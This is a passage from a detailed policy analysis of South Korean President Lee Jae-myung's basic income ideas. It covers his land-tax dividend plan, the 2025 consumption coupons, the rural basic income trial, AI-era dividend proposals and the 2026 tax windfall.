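- A family with land worth 1 billion won pays 10 million and loses 6.13 million.

A family of four breaks even if its land is worth 387 million won; the tax doesn't apply to buildings. In general, everyone who owns less land than the average per person gains. That average is far above what a typical person owns because a small number of people own a great deal of land. Companies raise it further because they pay the tax on their land but receive no dividend.

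The Gyeonggi Research Institute, the provincial think tank that evaluated Lee's youth payments, reached a similar result in a 2022 analysis. It estimated that a tax of 1.1 percent would raise 80 trillion won and increase the net income of 85 percent of households, according to *Did South Korea just elect a Georgist President?* in Progress and Poverty, a newsletter that supports land taxes. Estimates of the yield differ widely, though. Lee had said that a 1 percent tax would raise 50 trillion won. Na, in *Lee Jae-myung*, reports that raising the overall tax on property holding from 0.17 to 1 percent of its value would raise 30 trillion. The yearly dividend would be about 580,000 won under the lowest estimate, 970,000 won under Lee's and 1.55 million won under the institute's. Part of the difference may come from whether an estimate subtracts the existing taxes that the new one would replace,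 but that can hardly explain all of it.

The share of winners also depends on household size. A single person breaks even at land worth only 97 million won, so an elderly widow living alone in the family home could lose while a family of four on equally valuable land would gain. She might also have little cash to pay the tax. Yoon Suk Yeol, Lee's conservative opponent, made this point about retired homeowners when he proposed cutting the existing property tax. Under Lee's plan, people would have paid the tax in money but received the dividend in vouchers that expired.

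The effect on house prices matters more than either of these. Buyers pay less for land that carries a yearly tax, and the institute expected prices to fall. A homeowner could make a net gain of 1 million won every year and still see her home lose far more than that in value. Lee counted the fall in prices as a benefit because he wanted to stop speculation, and it would help people who hoped to buy. But over half of South Korean households own their home, and for many of them it is most of their wealth.

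Companies would also have paid Lee's land tax. The Asia Business Daily's *Based on the Concept of Public Land Ownership* quotes estimates from the Korea Local Tax Research Institute, which used rates of up to 2.5 percent for the largest holdings. The steelmaker POSCO's land tax would have risen from 2.9 billion won to 36.5 billion. Seoul National University Hospital, which paid none, would have owed 14.1 billion. Existing law taxes factories, farmland and forests lightly, and Lee's tax would have ended most of that special treatment. A company that pays more tax has to charge its customers more, pay its workers or shareholders less, or invest less. The 80 to 90 percent figure does not account for these effects.

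The same newspaper calculated that about 2.2 million of the country's 22 million households would bear the tax. Every landowner would owe something, so this presumably counts only households that would pay more in tax than they received in dividends. In one of its examples, the tax on a family of four with a single home worth 2 billion won would rise from 230,000 won to 2.26 million. If the 2.26 million is the bill before the dividend is subtracted, even this wealthy family would gain.

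### What his rivals said

Lee faced the hardest questioning from his own party. *Lee Jae-myung Under Concentrated Attack in TV Debate* (Lim) describes the first primary debate, on 3 July 2021, which Lee complained had been close to eight against one. Lawmaker Park Yong-jin said finding 50 trillion won by adjusting spending was like a martial-arts fantasy. Lee replied that he could do it even if Park could not.

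Lee had not answered the question, and his advisers did not do much better. For *Lee Jae-myung's Basic Income 'Baekgajaengmyeong'... Can It Succeed Despite Controversy?*, Koo asked Lee Han-joo, the director of the Gyeonggi Research Institute and the plan's main designer, which parts of the budget Lee Jae Myung would cut. He replied that a pledge states a direction, and compared it to a building's blueprint, which comes before the detailed design. That is true of most campaign promises, but this one would cost more than the defence budget, and its supporters wanted people to trust the state with their money.

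Lee Nak-yeon, a former party leader, attacked the long-term goal of 500,000 won a month, saying it would cost 300 trillion won a year, half the national budget. Lee Jae Myung answered that the goal was at least 10 to 20 years away, when the economy and the budget would be much larger (Oh Ju-yeon, in *The Core of Universal Welfare 'Basic Income' Heats Up Next Year's Presidential*). Even in a budget of 1,000 trillion won, the scheme would take 30%. By then 500,000 won would also buy less and would probably have fallen behind the state's living allowance, so the real target would be higher.

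Others thought the payment was too small. Critics called 1 million won a year, or about 80,000 won a month, pocket money, and Kim Tae-gi, an economist at Dankook University, objected to calling it income at all. Lee replied that 80,000 won was a lifeline for some. Kwon reports in *Lee Jae-myung on Basic Income Pledge* that Lee cited the "Songpa three mothers", a mother and two daughters in Seoul who took their own lives in poverty in 2014, and a man the press called the "COVID Jean Valjean" because he stole eggs out of hunger. Lee added that a family of four would receive about 4 million won a year.

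His examples support a payment to people in desperate need better than one to everybody. For the cost of giving 80,000 won a month to all 51.7 million people, the state could give 800,000 won a month to the poorest tenth. Chung Sye-kyun, a former prime minister, made this objection, saying that basic income takes money meant for vulnerable people and gives it to the wealthy.

Lee made two arguments against limiting payments to the poor. The first was that better-off taxpayers will not keep paying for benefits that only other people receive, so a scheme for the poor stays small. The second was about work, and he directed it at Seoul mayor Oh Se-hoon's "Anshim Income", which topped up the incomes of poor households. *Lee Jae-myung "Welcomes Sound Criticism and Debate on Basic Income"*, by Lee Young-gyu, reports the candidate's example. A family of four with no earnings might get 30 million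 won a year. If one of them took a job paying 24 million, the benefit would fall by 12 million, so the family would keep only half of the new wages.

The point about work is correct, especially if a land tax funds the basic income. A family that earns more does not owe more land tax, so it keeps its basic income and its wages, apart from ordinary income tax. But Lee's comparison leaves out how much more Mayor Oh's plan would give to those who needed it. The family with no earnings would get 30 million won under Oh's plan and 4 million under Lee's. Lee promised to keep existing welfare, which would narrow that gap but not close it.

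Some critics expected landlords to add the tax to their tenants' rent. Lee Han-joo answered that flats stand on little land, so they would be taxed lightly and most of the tax would fall on companies and large plots. The stronger argument, which economists usually make, is that landlords already charge what tenants are able to pay, and a tax doesn't reduce the amount of land, so the supply of rentals and the rent stay the same. This argument is weaker if the tax discourages building, which a tax on land alone is meant to avoid.

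He was less convincing on the worry that employers would use basic income as an excuse to cut wages. He said that employers would receive it too, but that gives them no reason to leave wages alone. He could have said that 80,000 won a month, which workers receive whether or not they have a job, gives employers little leverage to cut wages.

Sung Tae-yoon, an economist at Yonsei University, raised a problem that none of these replies addressed. He told Moon that a basic income needs money every year, and he doubted that earmarked taxes could raise so much for long unless the state owned a resource such as oil.

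### The retreat before the 2022 election

Lee had wavered even before he published the plan. He included basic income in his declaration of candidacy on 1 July 2021, but said a day later that it might not be his first pledge. After rivals accused him of changing his story, he promised in an interview on 12 July that he would definitely introduce it. In the same interview, which Kim reports in *Lee Jae-myung "Basic Income Necessary for Transformative Fair Growth"*, he said he could either start with a small sum for everyone and raise it, or start with larger sums for young people, rural areas or people with disabilities and add groups until everyone was included.

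When Lee won the nomination in October, he said South Korea would be the first country in the world with a universal basic income. The land tax then became a political liability. On 15 November he wrote on Facebook that people outside the top 10 percent of landowners, who by his figures stood to gain, were foolishly playing into the hands of malicious media and corrupt politicians if they opposed the tax. In a Realmeter poll, 55.0 percent called the tax inappropriate and 36.4 percent called it appropriate.

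Two weeks after the post, Lee said he would not create the tax if the people opposed it. Daum News' *Lee's true colors*, an editorial from The Korea Herald, complains that nobody could tell whether he had dropped the idea or only backed away temporarily. It also reports that his party had suspended Lee Sang-yi, a professor who criticised basic income during the primary, for eight months. The suspension was hard to reconcile with a promise to build consensus by discussion. By early December, according to Nam (2021), Lee was saying he would not pursue basic income itself without public agreement.

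The editorial's suspicion was reasonable. On 28 December, a committee reporting directly to Lee revived the land tax as the "land profit dividend". The Asia Business Daily thought the new name was meant to avoid the word "tax". At the same time, Lee was offering owners of several homes a temporary cut in the tax they paid when they sold, and lower yearly taxes on expensive property.

In January 2022 he turned to the second route, announcing payments one group at a time. Oh Ju-yeon, in *Lee Jae-myung's Pledge*, lists a rural basic income, 1 million won a year for artists, and 1.2 million won a year for people from the age of 60 until their public pension began. The last was meant to fill a gap in the pension system and had little to do with basic income. A campaign official said the payments were steps towards a universal payment, but could not say whether an artist in a village would get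 one payment or several. The campaign did not explain how it would fund the payments.

The ten pledges that Lee filed with the election commission on 11 February still included a universal payment of 1 million won a year within the presidential term. Fifteen days later, less than two weeks before the election, he told a rally in Uijeongbu that he would postpone basic income "a little" because the state's finances were in difficulty and the payment overlapped with other benefits (Baek, in *Lee Jae-myung "Fiscal Burden, Will Delay Basic Income Slightly"*). He lost the election by less than one percentage point, and there is no good way to tell whether basic income won or lost him votes.

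### Growth first in 2025

Lee kept promoting basic income after his defeat. In January 2023, as party leader, he took charge of a committee on the "basic society", his name for a country that guarantees everyone income, housing, finance and essential services. In August 2024 he argued for a rural basic income of 2 million won a year, citing Muju county as an example. Muju's budget was 22 million won for each of its 23,000 residents, so he thought the county and the province could each spare 1 million won per resident (The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung "Annual Basic Income of 2 Million Won"*).

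In January 2025, a month after Yoon declared martial law, Lee said at a press conference that creating wealth had become more important than distributing it. On 15 April a campaign official confirmed that basic income would not be among his pledges. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung Will Not Pursue Basic Income Pledge* quotes the official as saying that the economy was in crisis, growth came first, and even 250,000 won a year would be hard to carry out.

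The newspaper saw an electoral motive. Conservatives had called basic income a handout for years, and Lee now needed the centrist voters who had listened to them. This explains the timing better than the official's explanation. A payment of 250,000 won to everyone would have cost about 13 trillion won, and Lee was meanwhile supporting tax cuts. He had called for abolishing a tax on investment income, increasing inheritance tax deductions and reducing the tax on expensive property. He cited the public's hostility to the land tax, according to Progress and Poverty.

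Basic income is not among the Democratic Party's ten official policies for the election, which begin with AI and economic growth, but some parts of the older plans are. The party promised to extend the child allowance gradually to the age of 18, which would cover the same ages as the child and teen dividends of 2017. It also promised to expand local currency and the "sunlight and wind pensions" that give residents a share of the income from local renewable energy. It proposed no new tax to pay for these promises and relied on budget savings and expected revenue growth up to 2030.

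Outside that list, Lee kept a partial basic income for farming and fishing communities. He campaigned on the east coast in early May with a placard calling for it, and included it in the basic-society programme he published on 22 May, which The Asia Business Daily describes in *"Populism" vs. "K-Nvidia Funding"... Debate Over Basic Society*. So in 2025 he gave up the payment to everyone and the land tax that would have funded it.

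### A public stake in a Korean Nvidia

By then Lee had a different idea of where shared wealth could come from. On 2 March 2025, in a YouTube discussion run by his party's think tank, he imagined South Korea having a company like Nvidia, the American maker of AI chips. If private investors owned 70 percent of it and the people 30 percent, he said, the country might not have to rely so much on taxes. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung "If a company like Nvidia emerges"*, he reasoned that AI would raise productivity enormously, and that if a national fund or the state invested in it and kept a share, all citizens could live partly on the proceeds.

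In theory this would meet Sung's 2021 objection, because the state would own something that produced an income. It also changed who would pay. A land tax takes money from existing landowners, whereas the public would invest capital and share the risk in return for its stake.

Most critics ignored that difference. Han Dong-hoon, a former leader of the People Power Party, compared the idea to nationalisation under South American dictatorships. Lee Jun-seok of the small New Reform Party asked why any company would operate in a country where it had to pay corporate tax and then hand over 30 percent of its shares. Lee Eon-ju, a member of the Democratic Party's leadership, replied that a state that invests in a company normally gets shares for its money, and asked whether the government should only give support for free (The Asia Business Daily's *Eonju Lee*). Lee pointed to TSMC, the Taiwanese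 chipmaker, in which the state had held 48 percent. He argued that private companies could not bear the cost of AI alone, because 100,000 of the processors it needs cost about 5 trillion won.

A more serious objection was that the stake would shrink. The Korea Herald's *Opposition leader's state-owned tech proposal faces reality check* explains that a growing company raises money by issuing new shares, so every existing owner's percentage falls unless that owner buys more. Taiwan's share of TSMC fell from 48 percent in 1987 to 6.4 percent. Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia, held about 20 percent of it in its early days and 3.5 percent by 2025. To keep 30 percent, the South Korean state would have had to keep investing as the company became more expensive. Lee also assumed in his example that the state would pick the right company to begin with.

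The newspaper also doubted that such a stake could replace taxes, because technology companies pay small dividends. Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion and each year paid out roughly 0.03 percent of that. At that rate, a 30 percent stake would bring in $270 million a year, or about 7,600 won for each South Korean.

That understates the stake's value, because an owner can also sell shares. If a fund held the $900 billion and spent 3 percent of its value a year, as Norway does, it would have about 39 trillion won to spend annually, or some 760,000 won per person, not far below the basic income Lee promised in 2021. But South Korea collected 336.5 trillion won in tax in 2024, so even a stake in a company as successful as Nvidia would have replaced only about an eighth of that revenue. A fund that depended on a single chipmaker could also lose half its value in a year, a risk that Norway's fund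 reduces by investing in thousands of companies.

Lee described the idea more modestly in May, when he said that part of the profit from public investment could pay for some of the people's welfare. His party's official programme was more modest still. Four days after the broadcast, the party had announced a fund of 50 trillion won for high-technology industries, with money from the government, companies, pension funds and members of the public. The programme offers tax breaks to citizens who invest in the fund. Only people with money to invest could therefore get the tax breaks and a share in the growth of a Korean Nvidia.

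## What has Lee's government done about basic income since June 2025?

Lee's government has introduced two payments that resemble a basic income, though neither is the regular national payment he once promised. In 2025 it gave consumption coupons to almost everyone in the country. In February 2026 it began paying every resident of ten rural counties 150,000 won a month, and it plans to cover 36 counties in 2027. Lee has called for more than his government has enacted. In June 2026 he told The Economist that a mechanism like basic income was needed to share the excess profits of AI, and on 1 December he proposed a "data dividend" for people who use Korean AI services.

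### The consumption coupons of 2025

The government launched the coupons on 21 July 2025, less than seven weeks after Lee took office, and paid them in two rounds. Poorer people received more in the first round. The second round, which began on 22 September, excluded the richest tenth of the population.

| Recipient | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | 150,000 won | 100,000 won | 250,000 won |
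| People just above the poverty line and single-parent families | 300,000 won | 100,000 won | 400,000 won |
| People on the state's basic living allowance | 400,000 won | 100,000 won | 500,000 won |
| Richest tenth | 150,000 won | Nothing | 150,000 won |

Residents outside greater Seoul received another 30,000 won, or 50,000 won in areas losing population. The money came as local currency or as credit on a payment card. Recipients had to spend it by 30 November in their own area, mostly at businesses with yearly sales of up to 3 billion won.

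Most people therefore got 250,000 won. In 2021, Lee had promised everyone this amount as the first instalment of a basic income, but in April 2025 his campaign said that paying even that much every year would be difficult. The coupons were a single payment. At 150,000 won for 51 million people and 100,000 won for 46 million, they cost at least 12 trillion won before the supplements, and the government borrowed much of the money for that year's supplementary budget. It could borrow for a single payment, but a yearly one needs a lasting source of revenue.

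Private consumption grew by 1.3 percent in the third quarter of 2025, when people received most of the first round of coupons. That fits Lee's argument that such payments raise spending, but rising share prices and the end of the political crisis could have had the same effect. KDI, the state think tank, estimated that between a quarter and just over a third of the first national pandemic payment in 2020 turned into extra spending. If the coupons worked equally well, 12 trillion won of them would have added 3 to 4 trillion won to sales.

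Like a basic income, the first round went to individuals, rich and poor, and nobody had to work for it. But it was an emergency grant, like Lee's pandemic payments in Gyeonggi, and the second round wasn't universal.

### How the rural basic income works

The rural payment is much closer to a basic income. Anyone who has registered an address in a participating county and lived there for at least 30 days can apply, whatever their income or occupation. Each person gets 150,000 won a month, or 1.8 million won a year, which is more than the 1 million won a year that Lee promised the whole country in 2021. By the end of October 2026, about 493,000 people had applied and had received 516.8 billion won, according to 파이낸셜뉴스's *17개 군에 월 15만원 풀었더니…인구·가맹점 늘고 창업도 활기* (2026).

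The payment falls short of a basic income because it covers only some counties, is a two-year trial, and comes in local currency with unusually tight restrictions. In principle, residents must spend the money in their own town or township, though officials have grouped together townships with too few shops. People in towns have three months to spend it, and those in more remote townships have six. Each person can spend no more than 60,000 won of it a month at some types of business. Residents of Boeun county have asked for looser rules.

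The national government, the province and the county share the cost. The national government raised its share in its 2027 budget bill, as 김 (2026) reports in *농어촌 기본소득 지역 2배 확대…프리랜서도 육아수당 150만원*.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Counties | 10 from February, 17 from August | 36 (the bill assumed 35) |
| National share | 40% (60,000 won per person a month) | 50% (75,000 won) |
| Province's share | 30% (45,000 won) | 25% (37,500 won) |
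| County's share | 30% (45,000 won) | 25% (37,500 won) |
| National money | 234.1 billion won, plus 70.6 billion added in April | 1,165.8 billion won |

The 2027 sum implies a total cost of about 2.3 trillion won and roughly 1.3 million recipients, or 2.5 percent of the population. Paying everyone in South Korea at the same rate would cost about 93 trillion won a year.

Each province and county will pay less per resident, but their combined bill would rise from about 460 billion won to nearly 1.2 trillion because far more residents will receive payments. 김 (2026), in *농촌 기본소득 1.2조 확대에 재정부담 우려…정부 "지방재정 여건 고려*, likewise reports a warning, based on an analysis, that local costs would more than double.

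The 70.6 billion won provided in April paid for the seven extra counties and came from a supplementary budget. The dates suggest that this was the budget in which the government raised its tax forecast. If so, some excess tax revenue was already going into a partial basic income before Kim Yong-beom listed that as a possible use in May.

### Did the money bring people to the countryside?

The government's main aim is to stop rural counties from emptying. When people leave, shops and clinics close, which drives more people away. The government hopes regular spending will keep the shops open and reverse the process.

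이데일리's *월 15만원의 기적…인구감소 지역에 돈 풀자 청년 8% 늘었다* (2026) reported in June that the counties' population had risen by 4.5 percent in a year and the number of young people by almost 8 percent. By December, 파이낸셜뉴스 was reporting growth of 9 percent among people aged 19 to 34. But 정 (2026), in *[단독] '농어촌 기본소득 月15만원' 인구 5% 늘었지만 전입 절반이 60대 이상*, found that half of those moving in were 60 or older.

These figures can all be true because young adults are scarce in these places. If a county of 30,000 people, including 3,000 young adults, grows by 5 percent, it gains 1,500 people. Half of them could be over 60, and just 270 young newcomers would raise the number of young adults by 9 percent. The "miracle" in 이데일리's headline is therefore compatible with a population that stays old.

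Boeun's population grew before payments began. The government chose the county on 11 June 2026, and payments in the added counties started in August. By 30 July, 1,079 people had moved in and 269 had moved out. After births and deaths, the population had risen by 769 to 31,464, according to *농어촌 기본소득 통했다…보은군 전입인구 1000명 돌파* (소, 2026). The Korea Rural Economic Institute found the same pattern in the first ten counties.

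The promise of money probably attracted these people, since so many moved within seven weeks of an announcement. Livelier shops or better services can't have drawn them, because nobody had spent any of the money yet. This kind of growth also happens only once, because people who were already thinking of retiring to the countryside, or who had a parent's house to register at, will have moved first. Officials check that newcomers live at their registered address, but how many stay will only become clear if the payments stop.

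The scheme is an expensive way to attract residents. Paying everyone in Boeun costs about 57 billion won a year, or 74 million won for each of the 769 additional residents. But most of the money goes to people who already lived there, and they are better off for it. The case for the scheme is therefore stronger as income support for poor areas than as a way to reverse depopulation.

파이낸셜뉴스 also reports that population and card sales grew faster in the trial counties than in other shrinking areas that received no payments. This is the right kind of comparison, but migration between the two groups distorts it. If 100 people move from a county without payments to one with them, the difference in population change between the two counties is 200, even though the total rural population stays the same. A better test would count only people who moved from cities.

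### Did it help local shops?

Recipients had spent 93 percent of the money by the end of October. They would have lost any money they didn't spend before it expired, so we can learn little from this figure about whether shops sold more in total.

North Jeolla province has published more detail on its four counties, where the number of shops accepting the currency rose by 469, to 4,566, according to iNews24. Only 67 of these were new businesses, and the rest were presumably existing shops that signed up to accept it. Of the new businesses, 26 opened in townships, where residents had few places to shop. Sixty percent of shops surveyed said they had gained new customers. Basic income made up 41 percent of payments at participating shops in townships, compared with 20 percent in towns.

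Okcheon county made a more dramatic claim after comparing sales at one restaurant in each of its nine towns and townships. Sales from January to November rose 81 percent in a year, from 433 million won to 785 million, as 소 (2026) reports in *기본소득 통했나?"…옥천군 음식점 매출 평균 81% 늘어*. Sales fell at only one restaurant, which had closed for months because its owner was ill.

Nine restaurants are too few to generalise from, as the county's basic-income official said. The bigger problem is that the county's table covers sales paid in local currency, including farmers' allowances, relief for high fuel prices and the 2025 consumption coupons. Such sales would rise even if a restaurant's regulars ate there as often as before but paid with the new money. Total local-currency spending in Okcheon, which rose by 59.5 billion won, has the same problem. The county has roughly 50,000 residents, so ten months of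 basic income would have come to about 75 billion won. The increase was smaller than that, perhaps because the coupons had raised the 2025 figure or because residents loaded less of their own money onto their cards.

### Thirty-six counties, and perhaps for good

On 10 June 2026 Lee proposed making the rural payment permanent and raising it. He wrote on X that if a two-year trial had achieved this much, a permanent and larger payment would surely achieve more. He argued that county governments already spend over 20 million won per resident, so the payment was a question of priorities. He had made a similar argument about Muju county in 2024.

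Seo (2026), in *Lee calls for permanent rural basic income expansion*, reports that this time Lee also named a source of money, a special tax whose revenue the law reserves for rural areas. The stock market boom had pushed its receipts into the trillions of won within months. Lee wanted to spend the money on basic income instead of more rural roads and bridges. This is the clearest case of Lee himself suggesting that an unexpected surge in an existing tax should fund regular payments, although only for people in the countryside.

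Covering all 69 shrinking counties would cost 4.6 trillion won a year if the others are about as large as those in the 2027 budget. Spending on that scale is plausible while the boom lasts, but revenue tied to the stock market would fall if the market did.

On 3 December the agriculture ministry chose 19 new counties, bringing the total to 36. Some will add their own money. According to iNews24, Goesan will pay 200,000 won a month, Danyang 170,000 and Yeongdong 160,000. Prime Minister Han Seong-sook had said in November that the government should spend more than the 1.1 trillion won it had budgeted.

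The expansion makes it harder to find out whether the payment works. It also comes early, as 김's report on local costs notes among its criticisms, because the first payments are less than a year old and the official evaluation isn't finished. With 17 counties in the trial, researchers could compare them with 52 shrinking counties outside it. From 2027 only 33 will remain outside, and they may be the ones that couldn't afford their share or didn't want the scheme. The government could have drawn lots among willing counties, as Gyeonggi did when it chose Cheongsan. Ending payments to 1.3 million people after the trial would also be politically difficult, whatever the evaluation found.

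Some supporters of a larger welfare state criticized the same budget. Health, welfare and employment spending would rise by 9.3 percent, compared with 12.8 percent for total spending. Oh Geon-ho, who co-leads a welfare campaign group, said the government had "mega projects" for growth but none for the safety net, even in a year of plentiful tax revenue.

### From basic society to "AI basic society"

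During his 2025 campaign, Lee promised a Basic Society Committee. Income is only one part of what he means by a basic society, so the government can pursue that goal without paying anyone a basic income.

The idea entered AI policy in September 2025, when a new National AI Strategy Committee set out three aims: a strong AI industry, the use of AI throughout the country, and a contribution to a "global AI basic society". In February, after public consultation, the committee and the science ministry published the *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), a national AI plan for 2026 to 2028. "AI basic society" is the eleventh of its twelve areas.

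The plan's summary describes services and mentions no regular payment to citizens or share in AI companies' profits. People now have to apply for most benefits, and those who don't know about a benefit go without it. The committee wants AI to find people who qualify. It also wants to improve emergency and remote medicine and help people and AI work together. It recommends changes to several laws, including those on social security and child allowance. The summary requires ministries to draw up a further plan for the AI basic society, so much of the content was still to come in February.

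Supporters of basic income often argue that means-tested welfare misses people who are entitled to it. Automatic benefits would solve that problem without making the benefits universal, so the plan could weaken one argument for a basic income if it succeeded.

Kim Yong-beom's July version, a right to computing power, was even further from cash. "If cash helps people consume, computing helps them produce," he wrote, according to *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says* (Bahk, 2026). Lee, by contrast, had defended basic income for years because it helped people consume.

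### What Lee and his prime minister said in June 2026

At a press conference on 8 June, Lee responded to a reporter's question about the Samsung bonus dispute by discussing whether companies should share their excess profits. He accepted part of the case for sharing them, saying that workers and investors had contributed to the profits, as had taxpayers by funding subsidies. But he urged caution even in debating the idea. He said that if South Korea alone made companies give up part of their profits, they would leave and foreign firms would stay away. He expected the issue to become a global problem and wanted countries to discuss it together (Yi (2026), in *President urges prudent approach on sharing excess corporate gains*).

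Lee kept excess tax revenue separate from this. On 13 May, defending Kim, he wrote about distributing that revenue to the public. Less than four weeks later, his own priority was to invest it in long-term growth and future generations, and he did not want to put debt repayment first.

The Economist published its interview with Lee on 10 June, the day he posted about the rural payment. The Korean news agency News1 quotes him as saying that a new mechanism like basic income was needed to return part of the excess profits from AI to the people (*李대통령 "AI발 초과이익 국민에 돌려주기 위해 기본소득 같은 새 메커니즘 필요"*, 2026). He added that it was too early to act but that the country had to think about it for the long term.

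In May, Lee had disowned the phrase "excess profits" on Kim's behalf. News1 prints the phrase in English in brackets after the Korean, which suggests that it comes from the magazine's own text. English-language reports from the Herald group also include the phrase, but they differ on how firmly Lee spoke. 헤럴드경제's *Lee says odds of his own imprisonment or impeachment are 'pretty high'* reports him saying that such mechanisms "are needed". 헤럴드경제's *Experts say 'excess profit' concept is ill-defined* reports him saying only that a basic income paid from excess profits could be a highly useful option, because it would support consumers' ability to spend. Because these reports retell his words across two languages, there is stronger evidence that he used the phrase "excess profits" than that he said "needed".

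In the softer version, Lee says that industries with enormous excess profits may require a fresh look at the existing tax and distribution systems. Kim had not asked for any tax changes, so Lee's remark, though vague and about the future, was closer to a windfall tax than anything in Kim's post.

The presidential office quickly said Lee had not meant any specific company or issue. It described the subject as a challenge that the country "may one day" have to face to preserve the capitalist market. That explanation still left open whether the money would come from companies or from tax they already pay. Lee had also not defined "excess". His labour minister had recently used "excess profits" to mean what a company has left after tax, interest and running costs, which is its net profit.

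In both the press conference and the interview, Lee treats the sharing of excess profits as a real problem that he will not act on yet, so the two may be consistent even though they appear to conflict. The interview was published two days after the press conference, but he may well have given it earlier, so its publication date is not evidence that he changed his mind.

Prime Minister Kim Min-seok was more willing to experiment. On 24 June, at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, China, he said the government had no clear answer on how to distribute the chipmakers' profits, but one idea under consideration was to combine the wealth from AI with basic income. He thought South Korea had a responsibility to test this and tell other countries about the advantages and disadvantages (Financial News' *Prime Minister Kim Says He Is Considering Linking AI-Generated Wealth to Basic* (2026)).

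The government funds the rural trial from ordinary budgets. Tying that funding to AI revenue could have made the trial such an experiment. Kim Min-seok gave no design, place or date for another one. By the end of August he had left the government to lead the Democratic Party, and he raised the subject again in November when he called for a K-Bonus.

### Free AI and the "data dividend"

The government is due to launch its most universal benefit of the AI era, "AI for Everyone", on 15 December 2026. It will give all 51 million residents a free general-purpose chatbot, built mainly on Korean models. Groups led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT are developing it. The government also plans 46 public services that use AI, such as tax advice and electronic certificates, with 31 due this year. Personal assistants that help with money, study and retirement planning are to follow from 2027.

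The state supplies the companies with AI processors. In return, they must keep the essential functions free even after the support ends, but they can charge for premium features. The science ministry uses foreign models only where Korean ones can't do the job, so this is industrial policy as well as welfare.

Unlike money, the service is worth only as much as people can do with it. In *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (2026), Henry Haggard of the Korea Economic Institute of America argues that a government can decide to provide access, but whether people gain depends on what AI does to their jobs and how others use it to make decisions about them.

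Two weeks before the launch, Lee objected to the word "free". At a cabinet meeting on 1 December his science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, named free access to a service close to paid quality as its first advantage. Lee replied that giving it away was "not very desirable". ZDNet Korea's *李대통령 "모두의 AI 무료 제공 반대"…데이터 배당 제안* (2026) reports three alternatives that he asked the minister to consider:

- a "data dividend", which would reward people for using Korean AI, since their use produces data that improves it
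- vouchers for AI services, so that companies would earn more if more people chose them
- points for people who study with the service, which they could convert into local currency.

Lee worried that South Koreans are used to foreign chatbots and need a reason to switch. Under the original plan, companies get processors from the state and may not charge for the basic service, so they have little reason to improve it. Vouchers would give them a reason, because they would be paid for each user. Access would still be free for anyone who stayed within the vouchers' value.

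The data dividend has little in common with Kim Yong-beom's people's dividend apart from the name. Taxes on the chip boom would fund Kim's dividend, and people would have a claim to it as citizens. Under Lee's proposal, people would earn money by supplying data. A heavy user would presumably receive more than a light one, and an 80-year-old who never uses a chatbot would receive nothing. The study points would also come with a condition, unlike a basic income.

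Lee did not say who would pay. If the companies did, the payment would resemble the data tax he proposed in 2021 on firms that profit from people's data. If the state did, taxpayers would be subsidising South Koreans to choose Korean products. It is also unclear what the data would be worth. People paid per message have a reason to send pointless ones, and the most useful data may be the medical or financial questions they would least like to share. Bae suggested turning shared data into loyalty points, which would at least let users decide what to share.

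## What became of the tax windfall, and how much could it pay each person?

The government is saving most of the windfall and spending the rest on programmes, and nobody has received a dividend. In September 2026 it expected to collect 63.2 trillion won more tax that year than it had forecast in March. On 30 November the ruling party's leader suggested paying citizens a "K-Bonus". The most commonly quoted amount is a one-off payment of about 150,000 won per person. On 2 December parliament created the Future Response Fund, which is to hold about 129 trillion won in reserve. Paying everyone 1 million won a year permanently, as Lee promised in 2021, would require a fund about ten times the size of that reserve.

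### How large was the windfall?

Estimates of 2026 tax revenue rose by 88 trillion won in thirteen months.

| Date of estimate | National tax revenue in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 390.2 trillion won | Original budget |
| March 2026 | 415.4 trillion won | Supplementary budget |
| June 2026 | About 431 trillion won | Growth from January to April, extended to the whole year |
| 30 September 2026 | 478.6 trillion won | The government's new estimate |

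The last figure is 28 percent more than the state collected in 2025 and far above the previous record of 395.9 trillion won, set in 2022. 서울신문's *올해 초과세수 63조원 역대 최대… 총수입은 478.6조* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to corporate tax, income tax and the tax on share trading.

The June estimate in Financial News' *Tax Revenue Likely to Exceed Supplementary Budget Forecast by 16 Trillion Won* (2026) was so low because companies pay tax months after they earn the profits. Most big firms pay an instalment in August and September, based on first-half profits, and settle the rest the following spring. *올해 초과세수 '50조원+α'⋯미래대응기금 얼마나 될까?* (이효정, 2026) reports that by the end of July, corporate tax had therefore brought in only 4.4 trillion won more than a year earlier. Samsung and SK hynix had been making record profits for months, but most of the tax on those profits was not yet due.

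For the same reason, the state will collect much of the tax on 2026 profits in 2027. The government had expected to collect 412 trillion won that year. In July budget minister Park Hong-keun raised this to more than 500 trillion, according to Financial News' *Park Hong-keun* (2026). By September the government had based its budget bill on roughly 580 trillion, nearly 50 percent more than in the original 2026 budget.

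Corporate tax is expected to provide 37.1 percent of tax revenue in 2027, according to *내년 세수 37%가 법인세…의존도 높아 세수 전망도 '출렁'* (임하은, 2026). That is about 215 trillion won, two and a half times the 2025 figure. The headline of *내년 법인세 261조원 추정, 15년만에 소득세 넘어설 듯* (김덕준, 2026) gives 261 trillion, but at a 37.1 percent share that would imply total revenue of about 700 trillion, so the figure is probably 216 with two digits swapped. On either figure, corporate tax would overtake income tax for the first time in 15 years.

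Kim Yong-beom had warned on 8 May that forecasts based on real growth would miss much of this revenue. In the August issue of the KDI magazine, a finance ministry official puts expected growth for 2026 at 3.0 percent in real terms but 12.3 percent including price rises.

### How the state can use excess revenue

When the government collects more tax than expected, it can borrow less than planned that year without a new budget, but the extra revenue does not by itself entitle it to spend more. From October 2026, the government reduced its borrowing by cutting bond sales by several trillion won, according to 이데일리's *반도체 호황에 초과세수 63조* (2026).

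To spend the money the same year, the government needs a supplementary budget. It raises its revenue forecast, proposes how to use the difference, and asks parliament to approve the plan. The Asia Business Daily's *National Tax Revenue Up 3.8 Trillion Won Year-on-Year* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the government planned such a budget, funded only by excess tax revenue, in response to the economic crisis caused by war in the Middle East. Once parliament passed it, the forecast rose by 25.2 trillion won. The 63.2 trillion won announced in September was in addition to that.

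If the government leaves the excess alone until the end of the year, the law divides it. Two of the shares are percentages of "internal tax", which covers most national taxes but not customs duties or taxes reserved for a particular purpose. Suppose 10 trillion won of excess internal tax is left and nothing else:

1. Local governments receive 19.24 percent, or 1.92 trillion won.
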